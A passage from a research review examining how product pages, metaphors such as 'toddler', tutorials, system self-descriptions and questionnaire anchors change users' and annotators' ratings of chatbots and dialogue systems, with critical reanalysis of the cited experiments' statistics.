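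A more serious limit is that everyone took part in only one session. Someone who uses a model every day for a month has far more evidence about it than someone who has spent about 15 minutes on three odd tasks, so the page may matter less to them. Morabito and colleagues also extend their conclusion to public leaderboards that rank models by users' preferences. The one they cite, Chatbot Arena, hides the models' names until users have voted, so a model's reputation can have little effect on the votes.

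The experiment shows that a page of specifications changes what people expect from a chatbot, but it doesn't support the title's claim that their ratings after use depended more on the page than on the model.

### A toddler and a travel executive

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, used a much shorter description. They told participants that the bot they were about to use was "modeled after" some kind of person, and varied the person. In a preliminary survey, other crowd workers had rated how competent and how warm a bot with each description seemed. The researchers then chose one metaphor for each combination:

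| | Low warmth | High warmth |
|---|---|---|
| **High competence** | shrewd travel executive | trained professional travel assistant |
| **Low competence** | inexperienced teenager | toddler |

A fifth group read no metaphor. All the participants planned a holiday from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris by typing to what was presented as a bot, which had to find them a hotel and two flights. Five customer-support workers actually wrote the replies, following a script where they could and looking up hotels and flights in a small database. The researchers assigned the workers to conditions at random, and the workers did not know which metaphor a participant had read. This helped keep the service the same across groups. At the end, the researchers asked participants how they thought the system worked and excluded 13 who suspected a human, which left 140.

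The metaphors changed expectations in the intended direction. On a 5-point scale, people who had read a high-competence metaphor expected a usability of 3.10, and people who had read a low-competence one expected 2.41. After the conversation the order reversed:

| Measure (1–5) | High competence | Low competence | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected usability | 3.10 | 2.41 | 0.79 |
| Usability after use | 3.58 | 4.02 | −0.48 |
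| Intention to adopt | 3.42 | 4.25 | −0.72 |
| Desire to cooperate | 3.69 | 4.39 | −0.86 |

The values of d are calculated from the averages and standard deviations in the paper. All three differences after use are significant, and the bot that sounded more capable scored worse each time. This is a contrast effect, and it comes from directly comparing the ratings that randomly assigned groups gave after use, without subtracting expectations.

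Khadpe and colleagues explain the result by saying that people forgive mistakes less readily in a system they expect to be competent. Their averages suggest a slightly different explanation. The high-competence group expected 3.10 and gave 3.58, so on average its members were also pleasantly surprised, though less than the people who expected the chatbot to perform like a toddler. The high-competence group's ratings were more spread out, so some of its members may have been disappointed, but the typical participant was not.

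We can put these averages into the formula from the previous section, R = q + (a − c)(e − q), where e is the expectation and q the quality. The difference in ratings, −0.44, divided by the difference in expectations, 0.69, gives a − c = −0.64, so each extra point of expectation lowered the rating by about two thirds of a point. The implied quality q is 3.4, which is above what either group expected. This calculation assumes that the metaphor affected ratings only by changing expected usability, and a word like "toddler" surely affects them in other ways too. Still, it shows that Khadpe and colleagues compared modest expectations of a good service with very low ones, and did not test what happens when a description raises expectations above the system's quality.

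Describing the bot as warm had different effects from describing it as competent. Participants were keener to cooperate with a bot that had a warm metaphor (4.23 against 3.85), wrote more to it (101 words against 82) and talked to it for about four minutes longer. Khadpe and colleagues count this as partial support for assimilation. However, warm metaphors did not significantly change how warm or usable the bot seemed afterwards, or whether participants intended to adopt it. An automatic count of word categories found no differences between the groups' conversations, so a change in the service itself probably does not explain the effect of competence.

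A second experiment, with 120 people, tested how much competence a metaphor should suggest. It compared five warm metaphors, listed here from least to most competent: toddler, middle schooler, young student, recent graduate and trained professional. Each metaphor had 20 participants, and a sixth group had no metaphor. Intention to adopt averaged 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for the young student, 3.45 for the recent graduate and 3.35 for the trained professional. The toddler scored significantly higher than those three, and no other pair differed significantly.

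Khadpe and colleagues describe this as a steady fall in adoption as competence rises. With 20 people per metaphor, the study could detect only very large differences, so there may well be a gentle slope among the other four metaphors, but the clear result is for "toddler". People who had read no metaphor thought afterwards that the bot was most like a recent graduate, so "young student" also undersold it, yet that description barely helped. It seems that either the description has to be far below the service to help much, or the word "toddler" has some special effect. People may have found the idea of a toddler comparing hotel packages funny and liked the bot more for it.

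The first experiment is somewhat reassuring, because the teenager was also in the low-competence group and the researchers found no interaction between competence and warmth. But the experiment was too small to be conclusive. The paper's power calculation lists 25 people per group as enough to detect a very small effect (f = 0.05). Detecting an effect that small would take several thousand people in total, and groups of 25 are only enough to detect a fairly large one.

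In a third study, 80 people read one of the four original metaphors and rated how likely they were to try such a bot, without using it. High-competence bots averaged 2.95 and low-competence bots 1.50, a difference of d = 1.4. The trained professional scored highest, at 3.35. The toddler, which had earned the best ratings after use, scored only 1.63, close to the lowest. The experiments that collected ratings after use required everyone to use the bot, whatever description they had read. Given a choice, most people would have declined to try the toddler bot, and those who did try it might have been unusually patient or curious, which would also affect the ratings.

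Khadpe and colleagues also had 50 people rate the slogans of five real chatbots, including Microsoft's Tay, which became notorious for the abuse it attracted, and Xiaoice, its much-loved Chinese counterpart. All five slogans suggested high competence. The researchers see this as consistent with their results, but a trait shared by all five slogans can't explain why users embraced some of the chatbots and abused others. Tay's slogan also suggested very little warmth, which is a more plausible explanation.

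### Reasons for the disagreement

The two experiments compare as follows. A positive d means that the group with the more flattering description gave higher scores.

| | Khadpe and colleagues | Morabito and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Description | One-line metaphor | Page with a model's name and scores |
| Who or what replied | Hidden humans | Six language models |
| Task | Planning a holiday | Picture, job application, acronyms |
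| Gap before use | d = 0.79 | d = 0.43 and 0.66 |
| Gap after use | d = −0.48 to −0.86 | Said to be positive, no figure |

If the gap that Morabito and colleagues describe turned out to be zero or negative once they tested it, the experiments would conflict much less, or not at all. If the gap is real and positive, several differences could account for it.

One difference is the kind of description. A metaphor like "toddler" gives people a standard for comparison, and a bot that can book flights is very capable by that standard. A short conversation is also enough to show that the metaphor is wrong. But a few bad acronyms don't prove that a model labelled "GPT-5" is really GPT-3.5, so a user rating its intelligence can reasonably draw on everything she has heard about GPT-5 as well as on the session. If she gives the reputation and the session equal weight, half of the initial gap in perceived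 intelligence, about 0.33 points, will remain however closely she pays attention.

Experiments on the placebo effect of AI bear on this idea, although they tested software other than dialogue systems. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), participants worked on tasks with the supposed help of an AI that adapted to them, but the adaptation was a sham. People who had read that it would help still believed after using it that it had, though a little less strongly, and their measured performance did not change. *AI enhances our performance* (2023) found that people kept their positive expectations of a sham AI after using it, even when it had been described negatively. The belief may last because it is hard to notice a system failing when it does nothing.

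But the effect is not reliable. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), an AI label strongly raised how well participants expected to do in a pointing task. Their ratings of workload and usability after the task did not differ from those for the same task without the label. With only 28 participants, the experiment could have missed a small difference, but the large effect on expectations clearly did not carry over in full, possibly because participants could see when they missed a target.

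The choice of questions could explain some of the disagreement, but not all of it. Intention to adopt is a decision about the future, so a pleasant surprise might affect it strongly, whereas perceived intelligence is a description of the system, so reputation might matter more. However, Khadpe and colleagues also found contrast in usability ratings, and they and Morabito and colleagues used nearly the same words to ask whether the system was easy to use.

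The size of the gap between expectation and service is a better candidate explanation. In the combined view that Anderson's results favoured, people play down small gaps and exaggerate large ones. The customer-support workers posing as a bot in 2020 must have been far better than anyone expected from a toddler, and the toddler was the only metaphor that clearly stood out. Language models shown with a sibling model's page would usually have been closer to what users expected. The combined view also predicts that slight overselling raises ratings, which fits the results less well. "Trained professional" was only a little above what people thought of the bot without a metaphor, and it came last, though the groups were too small to make much of this.

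*From Expectation to Evaluation* (Sun, Dillion and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against the combined view, at least for judgements of advice. Its two experiments, with a total sample of 1,260, used short statements to raise or lower expectations and then collected scores for advice of equal quality. Both people and language models gave higher scores when expectations were higher. Larger mismatches between expectation and quality distorted the scores more. If those distortions were towards the expectation, they fit simple assimilation better than the combined view.

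However, judging a suggestion is more like an annotator's work than a user's. A reader doesn't have to act on the advice or deal with a bot that misunderstands her, so she encounters less that could contradict what she was told about the system. In *Label Effects* (2026), both human readers and language models relied heavily on a label saying whether a person or an AI had written a text when they judged how much to trust it. Using a language model as the judge therefore doesn't remove the problem if its prompt includes the description of the system.

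The remaining possible explanation is the task. If expectations matter most when the experience is ambiguous, as the research on advertising suggested, there should be more assimilation for acronyms, whose humour is a matter of taste, than for a hotel booking, which a user can check against her requirements. Results from the picture task, which had a visible target, modestly support this idea. All three groups reported that the model fell short of their expectations, with averages from 1.50 to 1.69 on a scale where 2 means "met", and the groups did not differ significantly. But on the acronym task, the Undersold group was significantly more likely to report that the model had exceeded expectations. However, this group also had the better models, which produced acronyms that GPT-5 rated higher.

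An experiment that tested each kind of description with both a good and a poor chatbot, on both a checkable and an open-ended task, could separate most of these explanations. The most useful condition would be a poor chatbot described as highly capable. Khadpe and colleagues did not test this because their bot was a competent human. Morabito and colleagues had 54 users in roughly this condition but did not report their final ratings of the model.

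## What do instructions, tutorials and the system's own words change?

The landing page and the metaphors described a chatbot's quality more or less directly. Most of what users hear about a system comes from instructions on what kind of thing it is, tutorials on how to use it, and the system's own greetings, prompts and apologies during the conversation. All of these can change expectations without praising or disparaging the system. Several also affect how well the conversation goes, which makes it harder to tell why the ratings changed.

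### A speech interface or a touch interface?

Kristiina Jokinen and Topi Hurtig told two groups different things about what a system was, without saying whether it was good or bad. The system, MUMS, found public transport routes in Helsinki and ran on a handheld computer with a touch-screen map. Users could ask for a route aloud, mark places on the map with a pen, or start a request aloud and finish it by tapping the destination. MUMS answered with speech and a map.

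Jokinen and Hurtig (2006), in *User expectations and real experience on a multimodal interactive system*, compared users' expectations of the MUMS system with their experience of it and found significant differences among various groups of users. Jokinen (2007) describes the same experiment in *Usability in Location-Based Services*. None of the 17 participants had used MUMS or anything similar, and all took a 15-minute crash course. The experimenters told one group that MUMS was a speech interface that also accepted touch, and the other that it was a touch interface that could also hold a spoken dialogue. Both groups then did the same tasks. Participants filled in the same form twice, first after the course about the performance they expected, then after the tasks about the system's actual performance. It covered speech and graphics, how consistently the system worked, how appropriate its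 responses were, whether it took the user into account, and whether the user would like to use it again.

The speech group seemed to find MUMS slower than the touch group did, although it responded equally quickly to speech and touch input. The touch group was happier with how often MUMS interpreted input correctly, although speech recognition worked similarly for both groups. Jokinen's explanation, a contrast effect, is that people tacitly expect fluent human conversation from a speech system, so they judge it more strictly than a touch system that also talks.

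For the map, the pattern reversed. The speech group found the map more pleasant and intuitive, while the touch group was more critical and felt that it fell short of expectations. Each group was therefore harder on the part it had heard was the main one. This reversal is the most persuasive result because if the touch group had simply contained more generous people, it should have rated the map higher too.

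A total score could hide such an effect. Suppose the speech group gives 3 for speech and 5 for the map, while the touch group gives 4 for each. Both totals are 8, so a developer who looked only at totals would conclude that the instructions made no difference.

The evidence is thin. With 17 people, even a nine-to-eight split between the groups gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if d is about 1.5 or more. Jokinen gives no averages or p-values for the comparisons above, and reports that a related difference, the touch group's greater willingness to use a speech-only version, was not significant. The significant differences that Jokinen and Hurtig mention need not all be between the two framing groups, because they also compared users by characteristics such as age and experience. Users under 35, for instance, were more disappointed with how interesting the system was. With so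 many comparisons among so few people, some striking patterns will appear by chance.

Another problem is that participants filled in the first form after the course, so their "expectations" already reflected some acquaintance with MUMS. Differences between the two forms, such as the touch group's disappointment in the map, may mean only that the group had predicted a higher score. The comparisons of speed and recognition are more informative if they concern ratings after use, as Jokinen's wording suggests.

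The instructions may also have changed how long the tasks took. MUMS took no longer to process speech than touch, but saying a sentence takes longer than tapping a screen, so if the speech group talked more, its tasks may actually have taken longer. Logs of how often each group spoke would help settle this, as would repeating the experiment with everyone required to use the same mode for each task.

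### Tutorials change skill as well as expectation

Tutorials make this problem much worse because they are meant to change what users do. In *From Novice to Expert* (1998), Candace Kamm, Diane Litman and Marilyn Walker tested a short web-based tutorial that people took before using a spoken dialogue system for email. The tutorial effectively taught novices what they could do with the system. According to *Tutoring in a Spoken Language Dialogue System* (Hakulinen, Turunen and Räihä, 2007), the study showed that such a tutorial can improve users' experience and their perception of the system.

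Practice seems to teach much the same thing quickly. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (2011) cites the tutorial study as evidence that novices perform comparably to experts after only two tasks. The researchers therefore counted users of NJFun, a telephone system that learned its policy from dialogues with people who each did six tasks, as novices for their first two tasks and as experts from the third. These "experts" completed their task in 46% of dialogues with the policy used during training and in 69% with the learned policy. The researchers suspected that the learned policy suited practised users slightly better, and suggested that NJFun might need retraining if most of its callers were new. So users' skill can greatly affect how well a system serves them, and even which policy serves them best.

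A higher rating after a tutorial could therefore come from S, the service term in the earlier sum, because trained users phrase requests in ways the system understands. It could also come from E, the expectation term. A tutorial that shows what the system can't do may lower expectations, while one with smooth example dialogues may raise them.

A good way to separate a tutorial's effect on skill from its effect on expectations would be to have some participants talk to a hidden person instead of the system. Half of the participants would take the tutorial, and half would read something irrelevant of the same length. Within each half, some would talk to the real system and others to a person who poses as the system and understands any phrasing. Knowing the right commands is of little use with the hidden person, so if the tutorial still raises ratings there, expectation is the more likely reason.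 If the tutorial added 4 points with the real system and 1 point with the hidden person, we could attribute about 3 points to skill. This assumes that the tutorial's effect on expectations changes ratings equally in both cases, which may be false if the hidden person performs much better than the real system.

Because novices learn quickly, an easier method is to compare ratings of a later task. If people with and without the tutorial perform equally well by the third task, any remaining gap in their ratings of that task can't come from a difference in performance on it. The gap might come from expectation, but also from the memory of a frustrating first call, so this test is less decisive. Developers could also give everyone the same tutorial, then praise or disparage the system to a random half of the users. Training would then be equal, but users who heard praise might still try harder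 or ask for more.

Hakulinen and colleagues compared three kinds of guidance for Busman, a telephone service for bus timetables in the Finnish city of Tampere. They randomly assigned 27 people to three groups of nine. One group had a web manual. The other two each had a software tutor that monitored their first calls, displayed the conversation in speech balloons and gave advice when the system misrecognised a request. The Form tutor also had an on-screen form for composing queries, which the Balloon tutor lacked. After 15 minutes of learning, participants had another 15 minutes to do 11 tasks without guidance, and then rated both the system and the guidance.

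The two groups received different kinds of guidance, but their ratings of Busman and their task completion rates did not differ significantly. The study had no group without guidance, so it doesn't contradict the earlier tutorial study. It was also too small to show that the kind of guidance is unimportant, because with nine users in each group, a difference had to be about d = 1.4 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

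Participants seemed to prefer some kinds of guidance to others, which might suggest that people can like a tutorial without liking the system any better. Form received the best overall evaluation and Balloon the worst, but the reported p < .001 overstates the evidence. The conditions' rank sums (73, 55.5 and 39.5) total 168, and each ranking of three conditions adds 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, so the test must have used 28 rankings, one more than the number of participants. Each participant also saw only one kind of guidance and could not have ranked all three. The rankings probably came from individual questions, and the same 27 people answered every question, so the rankings are not independent. No single question about the guidance showed a significant difference.

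Participants with better computer skills gave Busman lower ratings on five questions, finding it less pleasant and more irritating. With 27 people, each of these correlations must have been at least .49 in size to be significant at the reported .01 level. Computer skills did not correlate with error rates or task completion, so these users did not obviously get worse service. They may have expected more because they were comparing Busman with better software. Jokinen similarly found that experienced users were more critical of MUMS, while less experienced ones valued its novelty and paid less attention to practical problems.

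Skilled computer users may instead just be harsher judges. If so, we would expect them to rate the guidance lower too, but Hakulinen and colleagues found no significant correlation between computer skill and ratings of the guidance. This slightly favours the expectation explanation, though a study of 27 people could easily miss a real correlation.

### When a system sounds better than it is

Many users skip tutorials and go straight to the system, so their expectations come largely from the conversation itself. Walker, Fromer and colleagues (1998) point out in *What Can I Say?* that graphical interfaces are easy for novices because the options are visible on the screen. By contrast, a spoken telephone system has to describe its options or leave callers to guess them from how it talks.

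Nils Dahlbäck, who had worked on dialogue systems since the mid-1980s, thought that callers misjudge what a system can handle once it becomes fairly good. His 2003 draft, *The 'skyrocketing expectations' phenomenon in dialogue interfaces*, describes what he and other developers had seen. When a system offers a short spoken menu, people answer in single words or short phrases. They often stay within the limits of a somewhat more capable system too. But when its conversation improves a little further, they suddenly seem to expect that they can say anything to it. Developers had noticed this mostly in studies where a hidden human played part or all of the system.

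The usual explanations were that designers had failed to make the limits clear or that users were inexperienced. Dahlbäck accepts that both play a part, but adds that people evolved in a world of physical objects, which they act on, and other people, with whom they interact, and have no natural category for anything in between. So when a system seems enough like a conversational partner, they start treating it as one and expect it to do everything a partner can.

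Dahlbäck calls this a speculative hypothesis and did not test it. It rests on informal observations, and developers are more likely to remember and repeat the stories in which users asked for the impossible. He mentions Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass's finding that people are polite to computers even though they know computers are not people. A study looked for another of their social effects in a purely graphical interface and did not find it. This would fit his distinction between acting and interacting, but he warns that the study was small.

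Dahlbäck also draws support from a study of a timetable system with speech and graphics. In *The Role of Spoken Feedback in Experiencing Multimodal Interfaces as Human-like*, Qvarfordt, Jönsson and Dahlbäck varied how human-like the spoken feedback was, with a hidden human simulating parts of the system. Pernilla Qvarfordt's thesis, *User experience of spoken feedback in multimodal interaction*, reports that users preferred either no spoken feedback or elaborate spoken feedback. Dahlbäck takes this as a sign that people dislike systems that fall between a tool and a partner.

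The thesis suggests a simpler explanation, that limited feedback only distracted users. An occasional voice can be a nuisance to someone reading a screen, whatever that person expects. The more spoken feedback the system gave, the more users in the thesis experienced it as a dialogue partner. This change seems gradual rather than sudden, but three levels of feedback are too few to tell. A proper test would use many levels of fluency, keep the system's abilities the same, and ask users at each level what they think they can say.

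If the hypothesis is right, an improvement to a system could lower its ratings. In the earlier formula, R = q + (a − c)(e − q), suppose that better conversation raises the quality q from 2.5 to 3 and the expectation e from 2 to 5. If contrast is stronger, with a − c = −0.3, the rating falls from 2.65 to 2.4. If assimilation is stronger, with a − c = 0.3, the rating rises from 2.35 to 3.6, a gain of 1.25 when quality improved by only 0.5.

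The jump could also make the service worse. Callers who think a system understands everything may stop using the short phrases it handles well, so quality might not rise to 3. A developer could check the logs for longer requests and more recognition errors after the change.

Today's chatbots understand most of what users type, so the gap in language ability that Dahlbäck described has largely closed. But there can still be a gap between how well a chatbot talks and what it is allowed to do. A shop's chatbot may discuss a refund as well as an experienced clerk but be unable to issue one.

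Dahlbäck suggests giving some systems a visible character so that users know whom they are talking to, but perhaps not an adult, to keep expectations at the right level. This suggestion anticipates the success of the toddler metaphor. But the hidden humans in the toddler experiment gave good service, and a childlike character won't help a caller whose request the system can't handle.

### Admitting limits and explaining failures

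Developers can also tell users plainly that a system makes mistakes. In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (2019), Rafal Kocielnik, Saleema Amershi and Paul Bennett studied this with a scheduling assistant that looked for meeting requests in emails. Their techniques for setting expectations included an indicator of the assistant's accuracy, examples that explained how it worked, and a control for adjusting its behaviour. Such techniques prepared people for the assistant's mistakes and significantly increased their acceptance of it. The assistant was not a dialogue system, but these techniques would be easy to put into words.

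This fits a contrast effect, since people who know that a tool makes mistakes have less reason to feel let down. But only the accuracy indicator does little more than describe performance. Examples can also teach people which emails the assistant is likely to get wrong, as a tutorial would, and people may like having a control because it gives them a say.

In the same study, Kocielnik and colleagues compared two versions of the assistant that were both 50% accurate. One mainly avoided false alarms and the other mainly avoided missing real requests. People's perceptions of accuracy and their acceptance of the assistant differed greatly between the two. Telling users that the assistant is "50% accurate" would therefore be true for both versions, but it wouldn't prepare them for the kind of mistake they would see.

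Besides warning users beforehand, a system can explain a failure afterwards. *Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment* (Yadollahi, Doğan and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the value of an explanation depends on what people expected, using two online studies with about 600 people and two robots. Pepper is a humanoid on wheels with a fixed face, and Furhat is a stationary head with a projected face that can show expressions. The participants only watched videos, so they were closer to annotators than to users.

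The first study, with 200 valid responses, tested whether short videos could create high or low expectations. In the positive videos, a robot worked smoothly in a restaurant. In the negative ones, it failed to understand people, behaved rudely and shut down halfway through. Viewers rated how well the robot could perceive and interpret things on a 7-point scale. The median rating for Furhat was 4.0 after the positive video and 2.85 after the negative one. For Pepper, the medians were 3.71 and 2.71.

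One group saw a video of the robot doing its job and the other saw it break down, and the ratings show that viewers drew sensible conclusions from what they saw. This establishes that the videos worked, but it isn't evidence of assimilation. Yadollahi and colleagues take the ratings as consistent with the idea that high expectations improve perceived competence even when a robot's behaviour stays the same, but the robot behaved differently in the two videos.

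The second study collected 415 valid responses. Participants watched one of the restaurant videos and then a new video in which the same robot made three mistakes in a museum. It looked the wrong way while speaking, talked over somebody, and then either lost its voice (Furhat) or dropped an object (Pepper). In half of the museum videos, the robot apologised after each mistake and gave a reason in one sentence, while in the other half it carried on without comment.

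Explanations significantly improved viewers' perceptions of Furhat, especially among people who had seen it fail in the restaurant. They made little difference for Pepper. Yadollahi and colleagues conclude that a convincing explanation can matter most when expectations are low, and that a robot's body and style may determine whether explanations work.

The first of these results could also have a cause other than low expectations. Viewers of the negative video had already seen the robot fail without explaining why. When it explained itself in the museum, they may have noticed an improvement that viewers of the positive video had no opportunity to see. The researchers could have separated these two explanations by lowering expectations with a written description instead of a video of the robot failing.

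The comparison between the robots is also hard to interpret because their explanations differed. Furhat attributed two of its three mistakes to the person, who was too far away or spoke too quietly, and one to its own motors. Pepper blamed the person only once, and otherwise cited a faulty camera and an object that was too heavy. Blaming the person may protect a robot's reputation better than admitting a defect, and dropping something may be harder to excuse than garbled speech. Either could explain why Furhat gained more, even if its expressive face had no effect.

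Yadollahi and colleagues report that explanations increased satisfaction, but their satisfaction questionnaire was about the explanations, and only people who had heard explanations filled it in. Their answers can show whether viewers with low expectations liked the explanations more than viewers with high expectations did, but not whether an explanation makes people more satisfied with the robot than no explanation.

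The groups were a reasonable size for detecting large effects. Two robots, two kinds of expectation, and explanations either present or absent made eight conditions. Each had about 52 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.55 between any two conditions. Showing that explanations help one group more than another is harder, because it means comparing two noisy differences. The finding that explanations improved impressions of Furhat is therefore more secure than the finding that they did so mainly when expectations were low.

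### Statements that set expectations during a dialogue

A designer can write many such statements into a system, and a policy that chooses its own words could learn to use them, but only a few have direct evidence behind them. The MUMS experiment suggests that naming the kind of system affects ratings, and the metaphor experiment shows that describing its competence does too. The scheduling study supports telling people how accurate the system is, and the robot study supports explaining failures, at least for viewers. MUMS users were also disappointed with its speed and with how well it indicated when an answer would come. Announcing a delay might help, but the experimenters did not try it.

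Most of these statements can improve the service as well as change what the user expects. The table gives a likely practical effect for each. The last two mainly affect how the user judges the result. Any of these statements can be false.

| What the system states | Example | Likely effect on the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of system it is | "I'm a bus timetable you can talk to." | Users speak more and tap less |
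| How competent or experienced it is | "I'm new and still learning." | Users simplify requests or show more patience |
| What the user can say | "You can ask about departures or prices." | The system receives fewer requests it can't handle |
| What it can't do | "I can find your order, but I can't refund it." | Users who want a refund go elsewhere sooner |
| How accurate it usually is | "I miss about one request in ten." | Users check its work |
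| How sure it is of one answer | "I'm not certain about this fare." | Users check that answer |
| How long something will take | "This search takes about twenty seconds." | Users wait instead of repeating themselves |
| What it has understood | "You want buses from the university after six." | Users can correct a mistake early |
| Why it failed | "I couldn't hear you over the noise." | Users speak up or move somewhere quieter |
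| How hard the task is | "Most services can't answer this at all." | Little, unless users give up |
| How well it has done | "I've found you an excellent deal." | Little, unless users stop looking for a better one |

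## How much does the questionnaire itself move the score?

The questionnaire itself affects the rating a user gives. This effect is the term Q in the earlier sum of influences. Most experiments on it used annotators, so they are only indirect evidence about users.

A questionnaire can move the score because people often have no score in mind until someone asks for one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, review decades of research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. They expect this to be a small problem when one reply is clearly better than another, and a larger one when the quality being judged is abstract or touches on values. Satisfaction probably lies between these cases. A user knows whether her ticket arrived, but she may have no settled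 view on whether the service deserved a 3 or a 4.

### A reference reply worth 100 points

An anchor is a number or example that, when people see it before rating, draws their ratings towards it. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, tested one on 77 crowd workers. Each worker read 50 Reddit conversations and rated three chatbots' replies to each. They rated the replies for readability (whether they were fluent and easy to understand) and coherence (whether they fitted the topic). Workers could use any number as a rating, a method called magnitude estimation.

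The researchers randomly chose 41 of the workers to see a reference as well. This was the reply a person had actually written, with a score of 100 already attached. The other 36 saw neither the reply nor the score. The researchers also varied whether both questions appeared on one screen or each had its own. The average ratings were:

| | No reference | Reference scored 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 58.92 | 72.94 |
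| One question per screen | 61.25 | 69.02 |

The reference raised ratings by 14 points in one layout and 8 in the other, although the chatbots' replies were the same. With both questions on one screen, it raised readability ratings (from 64.97 to 83.13) more than coherence ratings (from 52.89 to 62.74).

Nearly all of the increase in ratings from the reference value of 100 came from about a third of the workers, those who took longer than average to finish. Their ratings rose by 33 points in one layout and 24 in the other (39.65 to 72.35, and 58.75 to 83). Among faster workers, ratings rose by only about 2 points in either layout (71.19 to 73.53, and 61.96 to 64.02). The estimate of a third is based on 50 fast and 27 slow workers. Two tables in the paper give different counts, but only these reproduce the overall averages.

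Perhaps slower workers studied the reference more carefully. The reference may also just have shown people which scale to use. Without it, a worker who can write any number may mark out of ten. Seven slow workers saw both questions on one screen without a reference. If three of them marked out of ten and averaged 6, and the other four marked out of a hundred and averaged 65, the group's average would be 39.7, almost exactly the reported figure. This is a guess, but it is easy to check because the researchers published their data. If it is right, much of the 14-point rise has little to do with anchoring as psychologists usually understand it.

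As Santhanam and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment also can't separate the effect of the number from that of the human reply beside it. The number is the likelier cause of the rise, because reading a good human reply would, if anything, make a chatbot's reply look worse. A better test would use a scale with fixed, labelled ends and show some workers only the human reply, some only a number, and some both. Repeating the experiment with the reference set at 50 wouldn't show which one caused the rise, because workers who judge each reply relative to the reference ought to halve their scores.

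### Raters who agree can still be wrong

Developers often judge a questionnaire by whether different raters give the same reply similar scores. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when the scores vary mainly because the replies differ and close to 0 when they vary mainly because of the raters and noise. In three of four comparisons it rose when workers saw the reference:

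| | No reference | Reference scored 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Readability, both questions on one screen | .74 | .92 |
| Coherence, both questions on one screen | .76 | .86 |
| Readability, one question per screen | .87 | .84 |
| Coherence, one question per screen | .15 | .73 |

The groups with a reference were slightly larger, and larger size alone can raise this measure if it describes the average of a whole group. But going from 18 workers to 22 would raise .74 only to about .78.

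Higher agreement doesn't show that the ratings became more accurate, because a cue that influences every rater will raise agreement whether or not it is informative. *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019) reports an earlier experiment with the same three chatbots, in which 40 workers used each of four forms. One form used a six-point Likert scale. On two others, workers could give any number and saw a reference reply, whose score was 100 on one form and calculated by a formula on the other. On the fourth, workers ranked the replies from best to worst.

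| Form | Agreement on readability | Agreement on coherence | Correlation between the two qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-point scale | .59 | .77 | .10 |
| Free numbers, reference worth 100 | .95 | .92 | .79 |
| Free numbers, reference scored by formula | .83 | .81 | .77 |
| Ranking | .75 | .80 | .50 |

Santhanam and Shaikh conclude that continuous scales give more consistent ratings than six-point scales or rankings. However, both formats with free numbers also included a reference, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the scale from that of the reference. The later experiment included free numbers without a reference, and agreement (.74 and .87 for readability, .76 and .15 for coherence) was not clearly better than with the six-point scale. The comparison is rough because the groups were about half the size, but it suggests that much of the gain in consistency came from the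 reference.

The scores in the third row came from two formulas. One counted words, syllables and sentences, and the other measured how similar two replies were in vocabulary and meaning. When Santhanam and Shaikh applied them to the chatbots' replies, the results correlated only weakly with workers' ratings, at between −.13 and .26. Yet workers who saw reference scores from these formulas still agreed with one another at .83 and .81, so raters can apparently agree well even when the anchor is close to meaningless.

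The forms that produced the highest agreement were also the worst at distinguishing a reply's readability from its coherence (last column of the table). On the six-point scale, the two ratings were almost unrelated, which makes sense because a chatbot can write a grammatical sentence about the wrong subject. When workers could choose any number and were given a reference, they gave nearly the same answer to both questions. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect that the reference pulled both ratings towards the same value. Some workers may also have favoured larger numbers for everything.

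### What the question asks and what the rater sees

Little evidence shows how much the wording of a question matters. Schoch, Yang and Ji (2020), in *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?*, argue that it could bias evaluations of computer-written text. For example, asking "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?" suggests that A is better. Their argument is plausible, but the paper is an opinion piece with invented examples and doesn't measure the effect. They also found that only eight of 51 recent studies with human raters reported the questions they had asked, so readers can't check the wording of the rest.

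There is better evidence on how ratings change with the amount of the conversation raters see. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) asked crowd workers to judge one of the recommender's replies from each of 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Some workers saw none of the earlier conversation, others saw part of it and others saw it all. They judged whether the reply was relevant (yes or no) and how useful it was (very, somewhat or not).

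Workers who saw less of the conversation rated replies higher. Siro and colleagues attribute this to the workers having no evidence against the reply. If a user asks for "another one like that", almost any film looks like a reasonable answer to someone who hasn't read what "that" refers to.

Workers who saw none of the earlier conversation gave the same usefulness label as workers who saw all of it in only 14.63% of cases. If both groups had picked among the three labels at random, about a third would have matched. The low figure therefore suggests that the missing context systematically moved many replies to a different label, although with 40 replies it is imprecise. Workers within each group agreed well with one another, and agreement corrected for chance was higher without the earlier conversation (.64) than with all of it (.56).

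The researchers then gave workers a short substitute for the missing conversation. Workers rated 60% of the replies as not useful when the substitute was the user's first request, which a program found by searching for phrases such as "recommend me", and 45% when it was a summary by GPT-4. So two reasonable substitutes for the same conversation can produce noticeably different scores.

A second experiment by the same team concerned what happened after the reply. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems* (2024), 84 crowd workers rated 100 film recommendations on a slider from 0 to 100. Some also saw the user's next message, which might reveal that she had already seen the film or couldn't stand its lead actor. The median ratings were:

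| Quality | Next message hidden | Next message shown |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 71 | 65 |
| Usefulness | 70 | 56 |
| Interestingness | 37 | 50 |
| Explanation quality | 25 | 22 |

Average ratings fell significantly for usefulness and rose significantly for interestingness, but did not change significantly for relevance or explanation quality. The drop in usefulness makes sense, since a film can fit a request perfectly and still be no use to someone who has seen it. It is less clear why interestingness rose, but perhaps a recommendation seems livelier when the user responds to it with enthusiasm.

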